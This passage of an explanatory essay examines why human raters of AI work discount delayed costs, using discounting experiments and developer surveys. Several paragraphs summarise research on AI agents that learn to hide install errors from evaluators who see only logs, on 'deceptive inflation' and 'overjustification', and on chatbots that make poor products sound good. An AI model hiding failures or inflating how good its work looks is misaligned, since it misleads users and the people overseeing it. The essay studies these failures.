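| Not at all after the first moment | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | Present bias, β = 0.75 |
| Exponentially | 0.03, 0.24, 3.00 | 0.97, 0.81, 0.25 | Exponential, δ = 0.25 a year |

Gabaix and Laibson consider the exponential case far-fetched. The middle row is more of a problem for the present-bias view, because a sharp drop in weight between today and next week is supposed to identify present bias. Raters who have to work out the later cost for themselves would show the same drop if they foresaw everything after today equally poorly.

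Changing one's mind as delivery approaches does not settle the question either. A patient developer with imprecise foresight prefers B two months ahead, then switches to A at delivery, when they can see the saving clearly but not yet the repair. They would not want to commit to B in advance, because they would expect to know more later. Many participants in the Berkeley experiment accepted a free commitment, which counts against poor foresight as the whole explanation. But few would pay for one, and Gabaix and Laibson cite such weak demand in favour of their account.

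They also describe a version of the model that is closer to how people review code. The later cost has N parts of similar size, and the reviewer thinks of only n of them, so on average responds to a fraction n/N of the cost. A reviewer who considers the growing database, the fragile dependency and the confusing variable names, but forgets the security patch due next month, has thought of three parts out of four and gives the total a weight of 0.75. If more distant consequences take more mental steps to trace and the reviewer can manage only a fixed number of steps, n shrinks as the delay grows, and at long delays the weights again follow a hyperbola.

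If this account is right, people should appear more patient when they know the subject better or have longer to think. Gabaix and Laibson collect evidence of both. In one experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, participants divided a tedious task between that day and a later date, and those who had an hour to think first chose more patiently. The hour might have improved their foresight, but the temptation to put the work off might also have faded during it, so the result doesn't rule out present bias. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) also provide experimental support, concluding that mistakes caused by the complexity of a choice would make people's decisions hyperbolic even if their underlying discounting were exponential.

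### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Gabaix and Laibson's forecaster sees the future imprecisely. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what an AI system learns from evaluators who cannot see some of what happened. In the paper's model, an evaluator uses what they observed to form a belief about everything that might have happened, and tends to prefer the option with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard training treats those preferences as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it rewards behaviour for how good it looks to the evaluator.

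One of their examples is an AI agent that has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. The agent can skip CUDA, try to install it normally, or try to install it while suppressing error messages. The evaluator sees only the log. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the agent may have hidden a failure or never tried to install it. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer that log to one with an error in it, and training then makes hiding errors the best strategy.

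Lang and colleagues prove a result for cases where what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. If no behaviour both looks best and is best, training leads to at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, the system looks better partly because evaluators overestimate it more. In *overjustification*, the system sacrifices real value to stop evaluators from underestimating it. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to plan what to do next.

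They were mainly concerned with work that an AI system does in the background, but their model adds up value over a whole sequence of events, and the evaluator might not see the end of it. A rater who scores work at delivery can't see anything that happens afterward. Code that suppresses its own errors would be a form of deceptive inflation if it passes today and fails in two months, and pages of reassuring comments could be overjustification.

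This kind of blindness causes a problem even for raters whose forecasts are right on average. Two quick fixes may look identical at delivery, though one will need six hours of repair and the other none. A rater who knows that half of such fixes fail counts three hours of repair against each. Averaged over both, w is exactly 1, yet the ratings don't show which fix will fail. Lang and colleagues show that this kind of ambiguity can remain even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect description of what the evaluator believes.

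When researchers built the evaluator's limited view into the training of simple simulated agents, the agents found the best behaviour in three out of four cases where standard training had failed, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. The method requires knowing what evaluators believe about the things they can't see, and nobody knows this about real raters.

### What should happen when someone states the cost

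The misprediction view mainly predicts that a cost's delay should hardly matter once somebody spells out the cost. If the developer is told that change A has a 50% chance of needing six hours of repair, they should count almost the full three expected hours, whether the repair would come next week or next year. A present-biased developer with a β of 0.75 would still discount those hours by a quarter. Gabaix and Laibson state that the discounting in their model would vanish if people were fully informed. Ratings should also change when raters learn the consequences, which Liang and colleagues tested by simulating those consequences.

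On this view, when nobody states a cost, it should affect the rating less the harder it is to foresee, and its date should matter only indirectly. A software licence that expires in a year, with the date on the first line of the file, should affect a rating more than an obscure memory leak that will crash the server on Friday.

It would be better to warn every rater about the repair and vary only its date than to compare ratings with and without a warning. A warning focuses raters' attention on the repair, and they may then overreact to it. Even if every rater is warned, the delay might have some effect if future anhedonia applies to costs, or if raters find it difficult to weigh hours now against hours later. A small decline in the repair's weight would therefore be compatible with the misprediction view, but a loss of a quarter within the first week would be hard to explain without present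 bias.

On this view, the same warning should work equally well for paid annotators and users, since it gives both the same facts. If annotators read that a stranger will lose six hours and still weigh those hours less than users weigh their own, better forecasts will not make the two groups' ratings match.

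## The third view: raters judge on behalf of someone else

On the third view, most paid raters have no "present" to be biased toward, because an annotator who compares changes A and B neither gets the 2.5 hours that A saves nor does the repair. Delayed costs count for little because the instructions include no question about them and the annotator's pay doesn't depend on them.

An annotator who merely cared less about strangers would still choose B. If they gave a stranger's time a tenth of the weight of their own, they would count A's saving as 0.25 hours and the expected repair as 0.3. To choose A, they have to give the stranger's later hours less weight than the same stranger's hours today. The rating scales give them a reason to do so. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a feature that works today earns points for correctness and helpfulness, while no scale covers repairs. If an annotator gives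 full weight to what the scales cover and a weight of 0.4 to everything else, the repair counts as 1.2 hours, less than the 2.5 hours A saves, so they choose A. The total weight w is then 0.4, whether the repair comes next week or next year.

Pay is unlikely to correct this, because a bonus that depended on the repair would come due after the typical six-week contract ended. If the buyer also keeps only the judgments that agree most closely, as NVIDIA's researchers did, an annotator gains nothing by looking further ahead than the others.

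### Who saves the time and who does the repair

The view does not apply to a user who rates work on their own task and will live with the result. That user gets the free afternoon and also does the repair, so if they neglect the repair when rating, the likely reasons are present bias and misprediction.

A developer who accepts change A and then hands the code to a colleague is a mixed case. They save their own time today and use up the colleague's later, so ordinary selfishness is enough to make them vote for A. If they value a colleague's hour at half their own, the 3 expected hours of repair count as 1.5, less than the 2.5 hours saved.

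### Dividing work for oneself and for another person

One experiment covers all three arrangements. Kölle and Wenner (2021), in *Is Generosity Time-Inconsistent?*, recruited 240 people for three weekly laboratory sessions in Cologne, always on the same weekday and at the same time. Participants encrypted eight-letter strings by looking up a three-digit number for each letter in a table that changed after every string. Each string took just over half a minute.

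As in the Berkeley experiment on planned work, participants chose in week 1 how to divide tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at several exchange rates, then chose again in week 2, when the first batch was due immediately. They did this for themselves and, separately, for another participant. In four further sets of choices, they divided tasks between themselves and the other person, with different combinations of dates. Each participant made 72 decisions in total. The researchers then paired participants, selected a decision maker in each pair by a draw of coloured cards, and applied one of that person's decisions, picked at random, to both. Everyone who finished received €40, however much work they had done.

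The table shows the average number of tasks across the exchange rates. The first two rows show the tasks participants assigned to week 2, and the other four show the tasks they took on themselves.

| What participants divided | Choice in week 1 | Choice in week 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own work, between weeks 2 and 3 | 23.85 | 22.73 | −4.7% |
| Another person's work, between weeks 2 and 3 | 23.35 | 23.05 | −1.3% |
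| Own work in week 2 against the other's in week 2 | 16.16 | 15.08 | −6.7% |
| Own work in week 3 against the other's in week 3 | 15.62 | 14.98 | −4.1% |
| Own work in week 2 against the other's in week 3 | 15.64 | 15.11 | −3.4% |
| Own work in week 3 against the other's in week 2 | 15.32 | 15.10 | −1.4% |

When participants chose for themselves, they put off work once it was due, and the estimates of β ranged from 0.909 to 0.916 depending on the method. When they chose for somebody else, they barely changed their minds, and the estimates were between 0.969 and 0.972, not significantly different from 1. The difference between the two sets of estimates was also significant. Carelessness does not seem to explain it, since 92% of choices for others moved in the sensible direction as the exchange rate changed, compared with 95% of choices for oneself.

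The second row is the one that resembles annotation, because somebody with nothing at stake weighs a stranger's work now against that stranger's work later, as an annotator does when comparing A with B. The result supports the claim that annotators bring little present bias to the comparison, although the margin of error allows a β for others as low as about 0.92. Participants also varied, and Kölle and Wenner classed 39% of them as present-biased when they chose for someone else, compared with 47% when they chose for themselves.

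In the code example, the difference is small. A user with a β of 0.91 would accept change A only if it saved more than about 2.7 hours, and an annotator with a β of 0.97 only if it saved more than about 2.9. A saves 2.5 hours, so both would correctly choose B.

The experiment also poses a problem for the third view. Participants had no stake in the other person's workload, yet they gave that person's later tasks nearly full weight, so lacking a stake does not by itself make people ignore a stranger's later costs. But participants saw both weeks' workloads on the screen, and their whole task was to divide them, whereas an annotator sees a piece of code and a set of scales. The third view can still hold if raters neglect later costs mostly because they are not asked about them.

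### When one person's work is traded against another's

The third and fourth rows of the table test a prediction that Kölle and Wenner derived from the first two. If people are present-biased about their own work but not about other people's, they should plan to be generous next week and become more selfish when it arrives. Participants took on 6.7% fewer tasks once both people's work was immediate. But they also took on 4.1% fewer when all the work was still a week away, and the difference between the two drops, 0.44 of a task, could easily be chance. Across all trade-offs between people, the estimated β for own work rose to about 0.97, and the researchers could no longer distinguish it from the β for others' work.

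This was not because the sample was too small. The difference had looked larger among the first 110 participants, so the researchers preregistered a second study with 130 more, a number chosen to detect it. In the combined data, the difference was no longer significant. They suggest that when a choice involves two people, participants have more to think about and pay less attention to dates. Participants also differed in ways that don't show in the averages, with 56% having a lower β for their own work than for the other person's and 42% having a higher one.

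The fifth row also applies to ratings. An annotator who checks code carefully works now to spare a stranger work later, as does a developer who turns down a quick fix that a colleague would have to repair. Participants in this position took on 3.4% less work on the day than they had planned, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. This is weak support at best for the idea that present bias makes annotators skip checks they meant to do when the checks benefit someone else.

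The dates made little difference to how much people were willing to do for each other. In week 2, participants took on about 15 tasks regardless of whether their own work, or the other person's, was due that day or a week later. Who had to do the work mattered far more. When both people would work immediately and tasks traded one for one, 32% of participants took none of the 50 tasks, and the rest took 36% of them on average. The table's averages leave out 58 people who took no tasks in at least one of the two weeks, so they overstate generosity. This suggests that the developer who hands over the code gives little weight to the colleague's repair, and that this weight depends little on when the repair happens.

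### Studies that point in other directions

Experiments with money give some support to the idea that an immediate reward for someone else doesn't feel immediate. In *What Is for Me Is Not for You*, Albrecht, Volz and colleagues (2011) scanned people's brains while they chose between sooner and later payments. Areas associated with reward were more active when one of the payments was immediate, but only if the participant would receive it. Participants also chose more patiently for another person. However, Kölle and Wenner point out that the experiment found no overall difference in present bias between choices for oneself and choices for another person. These two findings are compatible, because someone can be more patient for another person at every delay and still apply the same extra discount to any payment that isn't immediate.

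Ziegler and Tunney (2012), in *Decisions for Others Become Less Impulsive the Further Away They Are*, asked 70 students whether a person should take a smaller sum now or wait between a week and five years for $1,000. The money was hypothetical, and the person was the student, a relative, a best friend or a stranger. Students discounted most steeply for themselves, almost as steeply for a best friend, and much less steeply for strangers. Since the question was what each person *should* do, some of the difference may arise because people give better advice than they follow. The study measured the overall steepness k of hyperbolic discounting, so it does not isolate β either.

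De Oliveira and Jacobson (2020), in *(Im)patience by Proxy*, found the opposite using work instead of money. They recruited 220 students in pairs of friends and had them divide pointless transcription work between that day and a session six weeks later. Students could do up to an hour on the first day, and each minute they put off added between half a minute and four minutes to the later session. Each student decided for themselves and for either their friend or a stranger. Students who knew nothing about the other person's preferences assigned that person 2.1 fewer minutes of work on the first day than they assigned themselves, and so left more for later. The gap was 1.4 minutes for friends and 2.8 for strangers, but the difference between the two was not significant.

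Nobody chose the divisions that would have given the other person the most work, so malice was not the reason. De Oliveira and Jacobson argue that students were trying to choose what the other person would want, but wrongly thought that others were less patient than themselves. When students saw beforehand how patient their friend claimed to be, the gap for friends fell to about zero, though the change was not statistically significant. For strangers, the gap stayed at 2.5 minutes.

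That explanation would matter a great deal for annotation, because it gives annotators a reason to vote for A even if they foresee the repair and have no bias of their own. They might assume that the user wants the feature today and doesn't care about the rest. Kölle and Wenner lean towards the opposite reading of their own data, in which people know that others are tempted to put work off and overrule that temptation for the others' good. Differences in design may explain part of the disagreement. The American study had a gap of six weeks instead of one and did not try to separate present bias from general impatience. Its students were also unusual in doing about 39 of 60 minutes of their own work on the first day, when they had nothing to gain by it.

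The Cologne results hint at the same pattern. The estimated weekly δ for another person's work was between 0.95 and 0.97. If 0.97 held for eight weeks, it would reduce the 3 hours of repair to 2.35 and change the annotator's vote to A. But most of these estimates were not significantly below 1, and the researchers advise caution because the choices did not vary the delay. Estimates based on a one-week delay are a poor basis for predictions about eight weeks.

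The experiment whose incentives are closest to those of annotation found no clear difference in present bias between choosing for oneself and choosing for someone else. Ifcher and Zarghamee, in *Behavioral Economic Phenomena in Decision-Making for Others*, gave 190 students 18 decisions to make for themselves and for an anonymous participant. The students neither gained nor lost from the decisions they made for the other participant. In the first set of decisions each student faced, 18% of those choosing for themselves and 21% of those choosing for another showed present bias, on the stricter of two measures. The gap was not significant, but the test was weak because both figures were close to what random answers would produce and the choices involved money, for which present bias is mild. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) puts β for money at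 0.938.

Students did answer less carefully when deciding for somebody else. Some of the decisions were lists of choices between a fixed later payment and a rising sooner one, where a consistent person switches once. Students gave answers that made no sense on 2.8% of these lists when deciding for themselves and on 9.0% when deciding for somebody else. The rate for somebody else was only 3.7% if they had first made the decisions for themselves. Most students said they had tried to treat the other person as they would treat themselves or to get the best result for them, so inattention seems a more likely cause of the errors than ill will.

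Inattention could explain part of the conflict between these studies. Suppose a person paying attention would wait for the larger payment 30% of the time. If they answer a fifth of the questions at random, they will wait 34% of the time and appear more patient. Someone who would otherwise wait 70% of the time will drop to 66% and appear less patient. Carelessness when choosing for strangers can therefore make people look more or less patient, depending on how tempting the later payment is. Vlaev and colleagues (2017), in *Other People's Money*, found that people were less patient with other people's money, especially when their choices for others were more uncertain, and proposed that people become cautious when they don't know what the other person wants. In preference data, this kind of noise would lower *label consistency*, meaning how reliably a rater picks the option they value more,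 without necessarily changing how much weight the rater gives to later costs.

No one seems to have independently replicated the work comparison. *Intertemporal prosocial behavior*, a 2024 review, discusses the Cologne results alongside a study of donations to charity with delays of up to a year. In that study too, people's trade-offs between themselves and others did not follow from how they discounted for each separately. The researchers interpreted this to mean that some of the satisfaction of helping comes from making the choice and some from its consequences. An annotator who feels helpful when submitting a rating gets the first kind of satisfaction immediately, even if the user's code fails two months later.

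### Predictions about delay, instructions and stakes

If annotators neglect later costs because their job doesn't cover them, the date of the cost should make no difference. An annotator who gives a repair next week a weight of 0.4 would give the same weight to a repair next year. A present-biased user would also weight those two repairs almost equally, so experimenters would need a cost that falls today to tell the two apart. The user would give that cost full weight, while the annotator would still give it 0.4. The rating scales must not already cover the cost, so code that crashes today would be a poor choice, because it is incorrect and the scales cover correctness. An hour of tidying up for a colleague this afternoon would be a better one.

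This view also implies that annotators may prefer change A even when they know how much repair it will need. If researchers asked them separately to estimate the hours of repair, their answers could be accurate. On the misprediction view, their estimates should be too low.

Instructions should have a large effect. Adding a scale for "work this answer will cause later" should raise w sharply among annotators and much less among users, who already have a reason to care. The scale might also improve annotators' foresight by prompting them to look for problems they would have missed. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to tell every annotator about the repair and change only the instructions. If annotators assume that users are impatient, telling them to "choose what the user would want" should also produce more votes for A than telling them to "choose what will serve the user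 best".

Giving annotators a stake in the outcome should work in the same direction. If they lose part of a bonus when code they approved needs repair, they would have a reason to count the repair even if no rating scale included it. But they would also have a delayed reward of their own to discount. Checking takes effort today and the bonus arrives in two months, so present bias, which did not affect the comparison between A and B, could now weaken the bonus's effect on how much they check.

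## How large the discount is over weeks and months

Nobody appears to have measured how steeply people discount later costs when they rate AI work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists myopia among the human biases that could affect raters' judgments, but does not estimate its size. *A systematic review of delay discounting among workers* (Escobar and Vega Valero, 2026) found 16 studies, five of which recruited crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. All 16 used hypothetical outcomes, mostly sums of money, and none asked workers to rate an AI system's output.

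Existing preference data would be hard to use to estimate a discount rate. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a way to test whether stress changes what annotators prefer, and describes the data researchers usually have. The datasets contain the request, the two answers, the rater's choice and often the time of the choice. They don't reliably identify the rater, and they rarely record workload or time spent on the task. Researchers would also need to know what each answer cost later, when that cost arose, and what the rater expected.

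Any figure for raters therefore has to come from other kinds of choice. Laboratory experiments provide estimates of β, and two surveys of software developers show roughly how much value is lost over longer delays.

### Present bias across many experiments

The largest meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting, by Cheung, Tymula and Wang in *Management Science*, pools the results of 86 studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The average β is 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for non-monetary rewards (0.643 to 0.857). On average, people mark down money that isn't immediate by about 6% and other rewards by 25%, in addition to any ordinary impatience.

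People show more present bias about work than about money, but less than about rewards they consume, such as food. The β of 0.75 in the code example is therefore a fair average for non-monetary rewards, but it probably overstates the bias for hours of debugging.

Imai and colleagues had already pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles, including those from the Berkeley and Cologne experiments. In all of the studies, participants divided money or work between two dates. The best estimate of β was 0.95 overall. It was 0.98 for money, which is not significantly different from 1, and 0.88 for effort, which is about the same as the Berkeley estimate, at which the developer correctly chose change B.

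These confidence intervals describe uncertainty about the average, and individual studies vary far more. *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021), an earlier version of the larger meta-analysis, attributed almost all of the variation in estimates for money to real differences between studies. Adults from the general population were more biased than university students. Online studies found less bias than laboratory studies, while studies in schools and workplaces found more. Annotators are mostly adults working online, so it is hard to say whether they would be more or less biased than average. Whether participants' choices had real consequences made no significant difference, which is somewhat reassuring about surveys that use imaginary projects.

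Present bias also depends on how immediate the earlier reward is. In the money studies that Imai and colleagues examined, it was stronger when participants got the earlier payment by the end of the session than when they got it later that day. They also cite an experiment by Augenblick (2018), in which a delay of a few hours substantially reduced present bias. A developer who finishes early and goes home gets an immediate benefit from change A. But if the time saved only means a lighter workload next week, β discounts both the benefit and the cost of the repair, so it has almost no effect on the choice.

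### Results that researchers did not report

If researchers tend to report their results only when they find present bias, the average β will be too low. The distortion is greatest among small studies, because their estimates scatter more widely around the true value than those of large studies. Some small studies will show strong present bias by chance, and others will show the opposite. If the second group goes unreported, the remaining small studies will make people look more biased than they are.

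Cheung, Tymula and Wang tested for this by plotting each estimate against its standard error, a measure of its imprecision. If all results were reported, the points should form a symmetrical funnel, and the average β should be the same in imprecise studies as in precise ones. Among the estimates for money, β instead fell by about 0.16 for each 0.1 increase in the standard error.

They corrected the average with trim-and-fill, which removes the estimates that make the funnel most lopsided until it is symmetrical, then finds the centre of those that remain. It then restores the removed estimates, adds an invented mirror image of each on the other side of the centre, and recalculates the average. This raised β for money from 0.82 to 0.87. The corrected β in the later version, which included more studies, was 0.938, so the estimated discount on delayed money fell from 13% to 6%.

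The two meta-analyses differ on whether selective reporting also affects non-monetary studies. Cheung, Tymula and Wang found no evidence of it for non-monetary rewards. Imai and colleagues found clear signs of it in studies of effort, where imprecise estimates showed much more present bias than precise ones. Three corrections for it gave β values of 0.90, 0.93 and 0.99, and the last would mean that people have almost no present bias about work. In the version published in 2021, Imai and colleagues conclude that the difference between money and other rewards weakens after correction.

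The larger meta-analysis pooled effort with food and health, which could have hidden a problem among its effort studies. But the analysis by Imai and colleagues included only nine studies of effort, too few to determine whether it did. A β of about 0.9 is a reasonable working figure for hours of repair, though 0.75 is still useful as a generous allowance for present bias.

### What developers want from a library

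*Technical debt* is programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now and make later changes harder. Research on it provides the evidence closest to AI-written code on how people value outcomes less as the delay grows. *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt* (Becker, Fagerholm and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 33 developers at two large software companies in Greece.

Each developer imagined managing a project that was ahead of schedule and deciding how to spend the next week. One option was to spend five days building a feature planned for the next stage. The other was to spend those days adding a software library, a package of ready-made code, which would add no new functions but had a 60% chance of saving a certain number of days over the whole project. Developers filled in the smallest number of days saved that would make them choose the library. They answered first for a one-year project,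 then for projects of one, two, three, four, five and ten years. The researchers used the first one-year answer as the baseline and ignored the second.

They calculated each developer's annual discount rate as

discount rate = ln(F/P) / t

where P is the number of days the developer wanted from a one-year project, F is the number they wanted from a longer one, t is the difference in years, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 60% chance applies to both numbers, so it cancels out. A developer who wants 10 days from a one-year project and 20 from a two-year project has a rate of ln(20/10)/1, or 0.69. That is equivalent to a δ of 0.5 a year, because a day saved has lost half its value when it comes a year later.

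In *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering* (Fagerholm, Becker and colleagues, 2019), the answers ranged from 1 day to 80. The median discount rate was about 0.7 when the project grew from one year to two, and fell to about 0.4 for five-year projects. The median curves for the two companies were almost identical, but individual developers differed widely. One wanted 30 times as much from a two-year project as from a one-year project, while three wanted the same number of days however long the project lasted.

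Fagerholm and colleagues repeated the survey with 129 professionals and students in six countries. The median rate was again positive and fell as projects got longer. Some respondents wanted as many as 700 days. To compare respondents, they divided P by F for each project length, plotted the results from year one to year ten, and measured the area under the line. Someone who didn't discount would score 9.

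Respondents also said which of seven areas they had ever been responsible for, including testing, architecture, project management and maintenance. The median score was 2.46 for people with narrow experience, 4.26 for the middle group and 9 for people with broad experience, so at least half of the last group showed no discounting overall. Age, years of work, training and how flexibly their teams worked had no detectable effect.

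Fagerholm and colleagues speculate that broad experience makes distant outcomes easier to imagine. If so, the result supports the misprediction view, because present bias should not depend on how many parts of a project someone has worked on. The evidence is not strong, though. The researchers tested several background factors, and the p-value of 0.02 for breadth could easily arise by chance in one of five tests. People with broad experience may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure.

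In the code example, the annual rate of 0.7 and a delay of eight weeks give a weight of e^(−0.7 × 8/52), or 0.90. The 3 expected hours of repair would then count as 2.69, still more than the 2.5 hours that change A saves, so a rater would prefer B. The true weight at eight weeks could be lower, since the measured rates are higher over shorter periods. A hyperbolic discounter who halves an outcome's value over one year would give it a weight of 0.87 at eight weeks, count the repair as 2.60 hours, and also prefer B.

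### Why the survey may not measure discounting

The survey could not detect present bias, because any savings from the library come after the decision, even in the shortest projects, which last a year. β therefore reduces the value of the savings by the same proportion in every project and cancels out when the researchers divide F by P, so the weight of 0.90 estimates δ^t alone. Including a β of 0.88 would lower the weight to 0.79. The repair would then count as 2.37 hours, and the developer would choose A.

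A baseline answer of 10 days is not clear evidence about β, because wanting a small profit would explain it as well as discounting does. After allowing for the 60% chance, a developer who gives this answer expects to save 6 days for 5 days of work, which implies a weight of 0.83 if discounting alone explains the difference. One developer who gave it wanted the 5 days back plus 1 day as a marginal gain, then raised the figure from 6 days to 10 to balance the risk and as an additional incentive.

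A longer project also gives the library more time to save work. Suppose a developer is perfectly patient but thinks a worthwhile library should save ten days every year. The table shows the results of applying the formula to their answers.

| Length of project | Days wanted | Calculated annual discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | Baseline |
| 2 years | 20 | 0.69 |
| 3 years | 30 | 0.55 |
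| 5 years | 50 | 0.40 |
| 10 years | 100 | 0.26 |

The rates for two and five years match the medians from the Greek companies almost exactly. These answers would also produce an area score of 2.43, the median among German respondents in the replication and very close to the 2.46 for people with narrow experience. Other sets of answers could produce the same numbers. Still, one Greek developer explained that the library had to repay its cost "at least over every year", and many others may have applied the same rule. If so, much of the apparent discounting is a yearly savings target, and experienced respondents may simply have been more likely to treat the number as a total.

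Becker and colleagues also worried that some developers were mistakenly stating the savings per year. Their answers for long projects would then be too low, and their true discount rates would be higher than the results suggest. A reanalysis in the blog post *How much is a 1-hour investment today worth a year from now?* (2019) found that several developers wanted fewer days of savings from longer projects. Some individuals' answers fitted a hyperbolic curve well, but the answers as a whole varied too much to give much support to either a hyperbolic or an exponential curve.

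The formula also treats all the savings as coming at the end of the project. If the library saved time steadily, the average day saved in a two-year project would come only six months later than in a one-year project. A developer who wanted twice as many days would then have an annual rate of about 1.4 instead of 0.7, and the weight at eight weeks would be 0.81.

Developers' answers are compatible with a weight at eight weeks of anywhere from about 0.8 to 1, depending on how they understood the question. Even if the declining rates were accurate, they would not show that developers are impatient, because patient people with poor foresight can produce the same curve.

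### Later losses and later work

The survey asked about time saved, whereas the repair after change A is time lost. People usually discount delayed losses less steeply than delayed gains, a pattern researchers call the *sign effect*. For example, someone might accept much less than $100 today instead of $100 next year, but be unwilling to pay much more than $100 next year to avoid paying $100 today.

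*Introducing Upfront Money Can Decrease Discounting in Intertemporal Choices with Losses* explains that people discount losses and therefore tend to postpone them, but that laboratory studies typically find steeper discounting for gains. An early study by Thaler estimated that discount rates for gains were three to ten times those for losses, according to *Are Impulsive Decisions Always Irrational?*. Escobar and Vega Valero list this difference, called the sign effect, among the consistent findings in studies of workers. Some people prefer to get a loss over with. In the experiments in *The effects of materialism and ego depletion on intertemporal choice*, participants facing losses mostly chose the smaller, immediate one.

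If the developers' rate of 0.7 is a rate for gains, Thaler's ratios imply a rate between 0.07 and 0.23 for losses. The weight at eight weeks would then be between 0.96 and 0.99, and the 3 expected hours of repair would count as at least 2.89. Monetary costs, such as an unexpectedly large server bill or a legal settlement over a badly drafted contract, should also keep almost their full weight.

A repair is work, however, and people may treat future work differently from future payments. Becker and colleagues describe research by Soman and colleagues in which people appeared to discount the effort of redeeming a coupon more steeply than the reward, so redeeming it seemed more attractive when it was further away. The sign effect would predict the opposite. This finding suggests that developers may worry too little about a repair they will have to do in two months.

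The meta-analyses avoid part of this difficulty because participants in the effort experiments were already choosing when to bear a cost. A β of 0.88 for effort describes how people postpone unpleasant work, so it needs no further increase for the sign effect. For a repair measured in hours, these estimates are more relevant than discount rates for money or for time saved by a library.

### The largest cost that present bias can excuse

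The estimates of β and δ set a limit on how bad a piece of work can be before present bias stops being a sufficient explanation for its approval. Suppose the work gives a user an immediate benefit b and causes a cost c after a delay t. A user who foresees the cost correctly and will bear it themselves approves if

b ≥ βδ^t × c

Dividing both sides by b and by βδ^t gives

c/b ≤ 1/(βδ^t)

The left side is the later cost for each unit of immediate benefit. With a β of 0.75 and a δ of 0.95 a year, the right side is 1.34 for a delay of eight weeks, so a user would accept at most 1.34 hours of expected repair for each hour saved today. With the average β for money, 0.938, the limit is 1.07 hours.

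The table compares several estimates of β, with two values of δ. The lower δ corresponds to the rate of 0.7 a year from the Greek survey.

| Estimate of β | Limit at eight weeks, δ = 0.95 a year | Limit at eight weeks, δ = 0.50 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.938, average for money | 1.07 | 1.19 |
| 0.88, average for effort before correction | 1.15 | 1.27 |
| 0.75, average for non-monetary rewards | 1.34 | 1.48 |
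| 0.643, lower end of the interval for non-monetary rewards | 1.57 | 1.73 |

Change A adds 1.2 hours of work later for each hour it saves now, so present bias alone could explain its approval under some of these assumptions. But a change that saves 2.5 hours today and causes an expected 10 hours of repair in eight weeks has a ratio of 4. A user who knew this would approve it only if their total weight w were 0.25 or less, far below any average in the table. If most users approved such changes, they probably either didn't foresee the repair or expected somebody else to do it.

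Misprediction can easily produce weights that low. The rater who put the chance of repair at 10% instead of 50% had a w of 0.2, and would accept up to five hours of expected repair for each hour saved. Present bias would lead annotators who weigh a stranger's time at both dates to accept only about 1.04 hours of known repair for each hour saved, because their β is closer to 0.97. Present bias could still stop them from checking the code and finding the problem, and the formula does not apply then because they never learn of the cost.

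The limit is higher in some studies of money. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) quotes a hyperbolic rate of 0.013 a day for a group of ordinary people who took a standard questionnaire. That gives a weight of 0.58 at eight weeks and a limit of 1.73. But the questionnaire measures overall discounting of money, not present bias, and people's choices about money are a poor guide to their choices about work.

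Some raters may also discount more steeply than average. In three of the studies that Escobar and Vega Valero reviewed, crowdworkers discounted more steeply after imagining a sudden loss of income, which may be familiar to annotators with irregular work. In another of the studies, managers and other employees in Mexico discounted their organisation's money more steeply than their own, and a developer might do the same with their employer's time. Laboratory estimates may also understate the bias, since Reddinger found much stronger bias when a choice was certain to take effect. Even so, an individual who foresaw the cost would need a β of about 0.25 to approve work with a ratio of 4, assuming δ is close to 1.

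The limit describes which option a user values more, not every vote they cast. People with low label consistency will sometimes pick the option they value less, especially when they value the two almost equally. Occasional approval of work with very high delayed costs is therefore compatible with any value of β. To show that something other than present bias is involved, researchers would need to find that users choose such work more often than not.

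A more serious exception arises when users can prevent the cost but keep putting it off. Suppose a change saves nine hours today but leaves behind slow tests that waste half an hour a week until someone spends ten hours fixing them. A naive developer with a β of 0.75 plans to fix them next week. That feels like 7.5 hours of work plus half an hour of waste, or eight hours in total, which is less than the nine saved, so they accept the change. When next week comes, fixing the tests would take ten hours that day, while waiting another week again feels like eight, so they wait. Any β below 0.95 would keep them waiting. After two years, the tests are still slow and have wasted 52 hours, nearly six times what the change saved.

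The developer in this example knew exactly how slow the tests were and how long the fix would take, but misjudged only their own future behaviour. Complete naivety is probably uncommon, as the experiment by Cerrone and colleagues suggested, but partial naivety could still cause some delay. This kind of delay can't happen when a cost comes all at once on a fixed date and the user can't prevent it.

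## Whether ratings change once the consequences are known

Raters may lower their ratings once the consequences are known, even if they expected those consequences. Suppose a user approves change A and rates it again eight weeks later, on the day it breaks. A user who had overlooked the repair should lower the rating on finding out about it. A present-biased user who expected the repair would also lower the rating, because the repair counted for about three-quarters of its hours at delivery and now counts in full. Researchers can separate these explanations by revealing the consequences straight after the first rating, so that raters learn something new but no time passes.

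Luck can also affect a revised rating. Change A needs either six hours of repair or none, so even a user who correctly estimated an average of three hours will find the result better or worse than expected. Over many such changes, these differences should cancel out. A fall in the average rating is therefore better evidence of over-optimism than any single revised rating.

### Shoppers who find out what they bought

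Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, revealed the consequences in this way to people who had used a shopping chatbot. The title stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a training method based on a distinction between two ways to value an AI system's answer:

- *Foresight value* is the total benefit a person expects, given what they believe after reading the answer.
- *Hindsight value* is the total benefit expected by a separate model of the world, whose predictions the answer has not influenced.

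Foresight value and hindsight value discount later benefits by the same constant factor, δ, and neither includes the present-bias factor, β. Any gap between them must therefore come from the person's beliefs rather than impatience. If a chatbot makes a poor television sound good, foresight value rises and hindsight value stays the same, so training on foresight value rewards the chatbot for raising expectations.

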